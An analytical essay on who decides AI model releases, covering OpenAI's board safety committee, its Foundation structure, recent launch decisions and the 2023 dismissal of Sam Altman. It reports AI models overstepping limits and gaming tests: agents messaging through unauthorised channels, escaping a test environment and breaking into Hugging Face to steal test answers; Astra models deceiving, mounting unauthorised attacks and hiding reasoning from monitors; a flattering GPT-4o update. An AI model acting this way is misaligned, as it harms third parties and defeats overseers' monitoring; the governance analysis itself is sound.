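Approval by the chief executive works only if people know who made the decision and that person faces consequences for it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major launches, but not to name the person who decided, who may be a delegate. Delaware courts rarely hold an officer liable for a careless business decision. The board can dismiss a chief executive, but only after the launch has gone wrong, when it may need that person to deal with the resulting problems.

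### Pay, revenue and rivals

The obvious objection to letting chief executives decide is that they gain from launches. A chief executive with a large shareholding becomes richer if a model sells. His defenders can reply that he also becomes poorer if it causes a disaster, and that founders who hold their shares for decades have reason to think beyond the next quarter, but a share price reflects damage to the company much better than damage to strangers. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive without shares still wants his company to win.

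Revenue puts pressure on the chief executive whatever his pay. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI had to drop the model just before DevDay, its event for software developers, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Revenue also pays for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, which a company short of money would find hard to sustain. But the chief executive sees the cost of monitoring every month, and the accounts never show the accidents it prevents.

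Competitive pressure is a harder objection to answer. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson thinks companies that are behind have huge incentives to push through safety concerns and catch up. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but the chief executive, who feels the competition most, has the final say on whether OpenAI has met them.

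A defender of executive discretion could fairly answer that directors worry about competitors too, and that a board which holds back a model may send customers to a less careful company. This weakens the case for moving the decision to the board, but it doesn't support letting a company decide alone, which is why Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

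### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, the update did well in standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch, so it had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable results. It launched the update, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, and it called the launch the wrong decision.

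OpenAI attributed its decisions to "we" throughout. Altman announced the withdrawal himself, but the company did not say whether he, a delegate or a product team had approved the launch. The update probably fell outside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days before, because flattery is not one of the three dangers it tracks. If so, the Safety Advisory Group may never have seen the update.

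The decision is a problem for the argument from information, because the people in charge had the warning and gave more weight to the users' approval. A company that sells subscriptions also has a commercial reason to trust that approval. A board might not have done better if it had seen the same good scores and heard from a few testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong. OpenAI responded by changing its standard for launches. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good.

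The episode more strongly supports the argument that a chief executive can act quickly. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because it still controlled the model and nobody had to convene a meeting.

### Anthropic's Mythos-class models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected companies and organisations. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it to those that could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Models of this class became generally available in June.

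Anthropic chose to withhold general access to the model, although it said in its technical report on the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say under that policy, so they are the most likely to have made the decision. It is less clear what part the directors or the trustees played, or who judged in June that the safeguards were ready.

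Anthropic's decision in April to restrict the release of its best model is good evidence for executive discretion. The company gave up about two months of general sales with competitors close behind, and no outside body made it do so. But the restricted release also brought it large customers and a reputation for responsibility, and because no rule required the decision, the same managers could choose differently next time.

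### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was deceptive and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to block launches over similar faults, and this time it acted before launch.

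Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision, but under the framework it belonged to Altman or his delegate. OpenAI has not said publicly what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the board's committee asked for the delay, approved of it or heard about it afterwards. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government appeared to have taken part in it.

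The standard that OpenAI applied is also not public. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had judged this model fit for release and its successor unfit, but outsiders cannot tell how much the two differed.

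The decision to hold back the model seems to have been costly and made for the stated reasons. Jackson expected some people to suspect a publicity stunt but found that unpersuasive, since many of the people who build these systems are sincerely worried and the talk of danger was unsettling investors. The decision is still little evidence of how often a chief executive overrules his safety staff. Companies have good reason to publicise a model they held back, but if a launch goes ahead over staff objections and nothing goes wrong, the public will probably never hear about the dispute.

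### When staff doubt that a model is safe to release

A chief executive might want to launch the company's strongest internal model even though many of the safety staff believe it cannot be released safely.

If staff disagreed with the chief executive about releasing a model, their disagreement would weaken the claim that he can be relied on because he has the best information, since they supply much of that information. The staff might still be wrong about the model. At OpenAI, they could read a summary and raise a concern, but the decision would remain his.

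If the company settled the dispute by keeping the model internal, most of the procedure would no longer apply. OpenAI does require safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and its advisory group reviews internal agents that are a large advance on earlier ones. But the Frontier Governance Framework, which carries the legal penalties, mostly applies to models the company has released. Thousands of employees may therefore be using a model to write the company's code without the chief executive ever having to decide whether to release it.

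## OpenAI's board safety committee

OpenAI's chief executive approves launches, but a small group of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can stop one. The board created the committee in May 2024 and put four directors in charge, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed and reinstated six months earlier. The others were Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's senior technical staff also joined.

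The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. According to Fortune (2024), the review began less than ten days after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. That team had worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Altman sat on both the committee and the board, so he was due to help write advice on his own management and then help decide whether the board would take it.

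He left the committee when the review ended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) described the SSC as an independent oversight committee with a new chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Managers would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

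That wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed. OpenAI also promised a unified safety framework that the committee would approve. But under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI published seven months later, the chief executive approves changes, so the committee seems to have less control over the standards than over the launches.

### A nonprofit above the company

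OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. It later built a business overseen by the nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to end that oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed its plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened.

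Under the version they accepted a year later, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. A special class of shares, Class N, gives the Foundation's board the power to remove the company's directors and the sole power to appoint them, however much of the company investors own.

The two boards are less separate than this suggests, because they have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the deal, reports that the Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

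### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states secured much the same commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* of 27 October 2025, which sets them out most fully, keeps the SSC inside the Foundation. The committee's members therefore owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and the company's board cannot replace them or abolish the committee.

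A committee of one corporation has no authority over another unless something grants it. The memorandum therefore requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Delaware's 2024 law on contracts with shareholders probably supports this arrangement, since the Foundation is a shareholder. The right appears to cover the development of models as well as their deployment. On paper, then, the committee could stop a training run, or stop staff from using a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

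The strength of the right depends on the phrase that follows it, "consistent with current practice". The practice OpenAI had publicly described was a power to delay a launch, which is closer to a veto than to a true right of approval. Kolter's account doesn't resolve this. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that Kolter said the agreements largely confirm his committee's existing powers, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The contract would presumably settle the question. OpenAI must give it to California's attorney general but has not published it.

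The SSC's power to halt a release is clearer. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee could hold back something like the flattering GPT-4o update, which posed none of the dangers the Preparedness Framework tracks. Kolter seems to read the power this broadly, since he told O'Brien that the committee's concerns include AI's effects on people's mental health.

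OpenAI's charter requires its directors and the members of the SSC to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The directors of another public benefit corporation would weigh the sales lost to a delay against the danger to the public, but OpenAI's must ignore the lost sales. They can still favour a launch, because most arguments for making a profit can also be made in terms of public benefit. A director may believe that humanity gains from having a better model sooner, or that it is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful companies.

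Someone also has to decide which decisions count as safety matters. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". If managers treated a launch date as a commercial matter, the directors could consider financial interests, and the committee's approval right might not apply.

The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Zico Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and any additional material they get on AI safety. He needs this information to use a veto. But he has a right to see only what the directors see, so he will not learn of a problem that managers keep from them.

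California can enforce these promises in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the clause sets no notice period and does not require his consent.

### Two formal requests for delay

In 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to disclose more in May 2026 as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's conversion into a more conventional business. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final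 review, which ended up delaying the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

The informal delays are better evidence of the Safety and Security Committee's power than the formal ones. A request for data can hold up a launch only if the company waits for the committee to finish, which suggests that in practice the committee has something close to a right of approval, a power the staff's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

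Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its powers, but not that it uses them well. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI released many models in those 20 months, so two formal requests could mean that the company's safety work was usually sound or that the committee was easy to satisfy. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it asked only for delays they found acceptable. A better test would be a refusal to clear a model on which a quarter's revenue depended, but there is no public record of one.

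### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI had a serious safety failure that did not involve a release. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could attack computer systems, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers.

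Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's later disclosures, describes how agents (copies of a model, each working on a task by itself) began leaving one another messages through an unauthorised channel on 12 May. Staff noticed in May but did not understand the significance. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages. After OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, the agents soon found another channel.

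About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face that involved over 17,000 separate actions. They stole credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Not For Private Gain says OpenAI took a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed something odd before it understood what it was. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warning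 signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI has disclosed only what the SSC did after the attack. The committee oversaw the company's review of the incident, and managers briefed it regularly on new security controls and how much the controls slowed research. OpenAI cited this oversight in a statement to Fortune (2026), while executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more information about the incident.

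It is still unclear whether the committee knew about the unauthorised messages in May, the suspicious activity that staff linked to the test in June, or the decision to resume testing in July. In 2024 OpenAI had promised the committee briefings on tests for major releases and on monitoring after release, along with regular contact with safety and security staff. Because the prototype was never meant for release, managers could have kept to those arrangements without telling the committee about it. The 2025 agreement seems broad enough to let the SSC stop such a test, but only if the committee knew about it, and no published rule requires managers to report an internal incident to the committee within a set time.

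California's attorney general may learn more about the incident. His office is investigating it, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and the agreement already entitles the office to meet senior managers every quarter.

### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI then had to decide whether to release Astra, its most dangerous model so far. It had paused some of the model's training and internal use after the break-in, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

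The SSC presumably cleared the release, but OpenAI mentioned the committee in neither announcement. The closest thing to confirmation is a TechCrunch story, republished in Ukrainian as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which says the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. If that is right, the launch needed the committee's consent. If the SSC has only a veto, it may simply have raised no objection. OpenAI's silence about the committee's role in Astra's release is odd, because in 2024 it announced that the committee had reviewed the safety tests of o1, a far less capable model.

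The evidence before the committee would have been mixed. Astra respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and found that Sol tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

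OpenAI answered that this happened largely when testers had asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A careful director could have accepted that, or replied that good test results are weaker evidence when the model is better at hiding bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's results later that month gave the second view some support. In August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model, but it is not clear which of their results, if any, the directors saw before the launch.

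### Part-time directors on two boards

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to run its grants and general operations, and six months later it still had no chief executive. Without its own staff, the committee has to judge a launch mainly from what the company's managers and safety teams give it.

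OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The directors could therefore give the SSC a team of analysts, and are responsible if it lacks one. Borrowed employees, however, would eventually return to the managers whose launches they had criticised. The Foundation could easily afford to hire its own analysts instead, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

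OpenAI's replies to this criticism have been indirect. Taylor testified in the Musk case that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain considers this a worrying sign of how the Foundation sees itself. That judgment is a little harsh, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers. A committee can check a laboratory without running one, though it needs people who can read the laboratory's results critically. The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November could provide some of that expertise if their findings go straight to the committee.

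The overlap between the boards is harder to fix, because the agreement permits it. Directors who sit on both must take annual training in their separate duties. They have no legal conflict on safety questions, since the same mission-only rule applies on both boards. In practice, though, they may have to ignore a revenue forecast they reviewed earlier the same day. These directors, including Altman, also make up nine of the 11 people who can change the SSC's membership and powers.

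As an observer, Kolter learns much of what a Foundation director might need to know about the business, without helping to set the company's commercial plans. More of the Foundation's directors could do the same, which would reduce the overlap while still giving the Foundation directors who know the business.

Some directors also have outside ties to OpenAI's business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* says that D'Angelo, a member of the SSC since it began, held shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. These ties are not evidence that anyone approved a dangerous model for release.

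### Paul Christiano's appointment

The agreement gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and he also joined the SSC. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback. He left OpenAI in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

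In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing fits, but a company that only wanted good publicity would hardly have picked Christiano, who was likely to announce on the day he joined that OpenAI was not managing its main risk adequately. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Few people outside the company could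 judge the committee he was joining by that standard.

He is the SSC's second expert who can question OpenAI's researchers as a colleague would, and its second member without a seat on the company's board. But if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members, those three, who sit on both boards, can outvote the other two.

Christiano's government job raises a separate concern about a conflict of interest. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, describes him as head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Another Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026), reports that he is keeping his post at the department and that the US government had not formally responded to concerns about a conflict. The second article is a weak source, since it is a self-published commentary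 that wrongly calls him head of the whole centre. Christiano's own statement does not mention the job.

If he did keep it, he helps to oversee OpenAI's releases while his agency tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. Those competitors could reasonably hesitate to show the agency an unreleased model. He could recuse himself, but then he would have to sit out either the government's work on OpenAI or any committee decision that relied on that work, and both the agency and OpenAI want him for his expertise. Leaving the government would resolve the conflict more simply, but it would hurt the agency, which has few officials who know the technology as well as he does.

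### The annual report and a public listing

OpenAI must publish a report showing its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found none by September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since, although a year had passed since the restructuring by late October. The agreement sets no exact date, so the company could perhaps argue that it has until the end of December.

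The critics want the report to cover when the SSC has used its powers, what it knew before the Hugging Face incident, what staff it has and what its contract with the company provides. OpenAI could publish most of that without revealing trade secrets. But the agreement does not require the report to mention the committee, so a report on the Foundation's grants and the benefits of ChatGPT might satisfy the agreement.

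The contract is likely to become public anyway if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. American securities law generally requires companies to file important contracts when they list. A listing would also put more pressure on the committee's protections, some of which are easier to change than others.

| Protection | Where it comes from | How it could change |
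| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | Its Class N shares | The Foundation gives up the shares or agrees to weaken them, after 21 days' notice to the attorney general |
| Directors decide safety questions on the mission alone | The company's charter | An amendment to the charter, which may need the Foundation's approval |
| The SSC approves the company's actions on safety | A contract between the Foundation and the company | The two amend it and promptly send the attorney general any material change |
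| The SSC can halt a release | The Foundation's grant of authority, confirmed in the agreements | The Foundation's board changes it, after notice to the attorney general |

The Foundation's control over appointments looks fairly safe. With some exceptions, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote for directors, so it would probably sell shares without that vote to the public. OpenAI would then be a controlled company, with a nonprofit in the position a founder usually holds. The SSC's approval right is less secure, because the two parties to the contract have mostly the same directors and the attorney general may learn of an amendment only after they have made it. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive the listing.

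If OpenAI went public, a share price that fell after every delay would put pressure on directors, whatever the charter tells them to ignore. Investors could also sue more easily over how the directors balance the company's interests, because they would need to own a much smaller share of a listed company to do so. If they sued over a delayed launch, OpenAI would answer that its directors may not consider profits when they decide a safety question. The investors would probably reply that the delay was not really about safety, and a judge might have to define the phrase, which OpenAI has not publicly defined.

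## OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

The SSC can hold back a single model. Six months before creating the committee, OpenAI's board used its much larger power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

On paper, OpenAI's board was unusually well placed to remove its chief executive. The OpenAI nonprofit still governed the whole business. Half of its directors were independent, and OpenAI (2023) stated that these directors held no shares. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, but Altman said in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control the company.

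The board had six members in November 2023. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn evidence from 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*. He waited until several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

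### The vote and the return

In October 2023 two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a summary of an interview Toner gave the next year. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", with screenshots mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

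*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November. They announced it the next day, saying that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman decided to leave with Altman.

Over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

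Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati, who signed first, and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign and join the subsidiary. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).

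The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which they could sell some of their shares to investors, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley testified that the board reversed its decision once the staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him. The directors agreed on 21 November to rehire him, and only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman's conditions for returning had included removing the old board and vetting its replacement with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

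### What the directors had not been told

Much of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from the 2026 trial. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who reported live from the court, writes that Toner said this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had consulted it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but her account matches Toner's.

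In remarks that Marcus quotes in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not rely on him to tell them which products and features had passed a safety review.

OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly set up a Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In 2022 Microsoft gave users in India access to a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified that the model posed no great risk. She objected because she thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

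It is less clear how far Altman was to blame for what happened in India. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, Madhyamam's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting, and Altman had not mentioned it. But the article also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against it unless the advice came from more junior staff. Altman may have hidden the breach from the board or learned of it late himself.

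The directors had weaker evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about sending the model to the safety board. Murati testified that Altman and Kwon had told her different things and that, to be safe, she had made sure the model went through the review. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had believed Murati without checking with Kwon.

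At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked their expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model proves safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. That is reasonable, because a chief executive who skips a review doesn't know beforehand that the model is safe. But Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that nobody reviewed the model.

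Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after his return, had defended him in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is some evidence about his character, but he had a strong reason to be open with a new board that was still deciding how much to trust him.

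KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about OpenAI's conversion, and the court did not have to decide whether Altman's dismissal was justified.

### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings the following March. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and not from worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them, or its finances. They also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate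 removal".

Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, calls the contrast between safety and trust a red herring, since misstatements about safety processes could have destroyed the trust. The lawyers' finding does not rule this out. McCauley testified that the directors were not confident that the information they received let them make informed decisions. A director can lose that confidence over a report about a safety review without believing that any particular model is dangerous. Still, the finding contradicts some people's initial assumption that the old board was trying to stop an unsafe product.

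The review is difficult to judge. OpenAI released only the summary, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out, so outsiders cannot see which of the directors' complaints the lawyers checked or believed. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too far removed from the process to judge the investigation. The summary does uphold the old board's right to dismiss Altman and the accuracy of its public statement, so it does not simply vindicate him.

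### Why the dismissal did not hold

*Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* recounts how Musk's lawyer used text messages from that weekend to question whether the nonprofit's board could really dismiss OpenAI's executives. OpenAI maintains that it can, and legally it is right. Nobody had to go to court to overturn the decision, because although the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, it could not make anyone else stay.

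Microsoft was offering to employ all of OpenAI's staff, which made leaving easier for them than for the Market Basket employees who walked out in 2014 after the grocery chain's board fired Arthur Demoulas. OpenAI's staff would take their knowledge with them, and Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

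Her answer was defensible because a nonprofit exists to serve its purpose, not to preserve itself. The board also had to hold that position if it was going to resist the threat. Sutskever did not share it, because although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which OpenAI's destruction would serve the mission, he was sure that the board was not facing them.

Destroying OpenAI might not have made AI safer. Campbell told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to put safety first. The signatories therefore included people who shared the directors' worries. It is hard to know how many signatories would have left, since signing carried little risk and the tender offer gave them a reason to want a quick settlement. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without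 Altman, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), but she also uses this claim to justify changing sides.

The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Altman testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not discuss why. According to Lopatto, he warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it". Courthouse News reports that Nadella could not get specifics from them either and called the affair "amateur city". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but could not tell whether the board had found something serious.

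The board had some reason to be discreet, because much of its evidence came from people who still worked at OpenAI. Murati could have explained the decision to the staff better than anyone, but Toner testified that she seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor. Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own support would decide it.

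To explain the dismissal more fully, the directors would also have needed to investigate more thoroughly. They gave Altman no chance to answer the complaints, and Sutskever did not speak to several people named as witnesses in his memo. Sutskever described the process as rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A slower inquiry might have leaked, allowing Altman to organise his supporters before the vote, but the directors could have suspended him while they investigated, as Market Basket's directors later did with Demoulas. A suspension might have caused the same revolt, but it would have been easier to defend and reverse.

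The board was not in the habit of using powers short of dismissal. After ChatGPT's launch, it could have passed a resolution requiring its consent for new products, as Delaware law allows, but none of the testimony describes one. Toner said the directors had been trying to improve the board's processes before the autumn of 2023, but most employees would not have noticed that work. They had little reason to think the board had a say in their jobs until its first conspicuous decision, which removed their chief executive. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way about the removal.

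### Whether a release veto would have fared better

A veto has advantages over a dismissal. When directors delay a model for a month, the staff keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, and an investor such as Microsoft has little reason to set up a rival company. The directors can also give a specific reason, such as an unfinished safety review, and lift the delay when staff complete it. Zico Kolter testified that nobody resisted the SSC's two formal requests for delay, which fits this view, although the 2023 crisis may have made managers more willing to cooperate with the committee.

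A veto would have been much less effective against the releases that troubled the old board. The directors could not have vetoed ChatGPT, because they didn't know OpenAI was about to launch it. If they had known, they might well have allowed it, since OpenAI regarded it as a modest research project.

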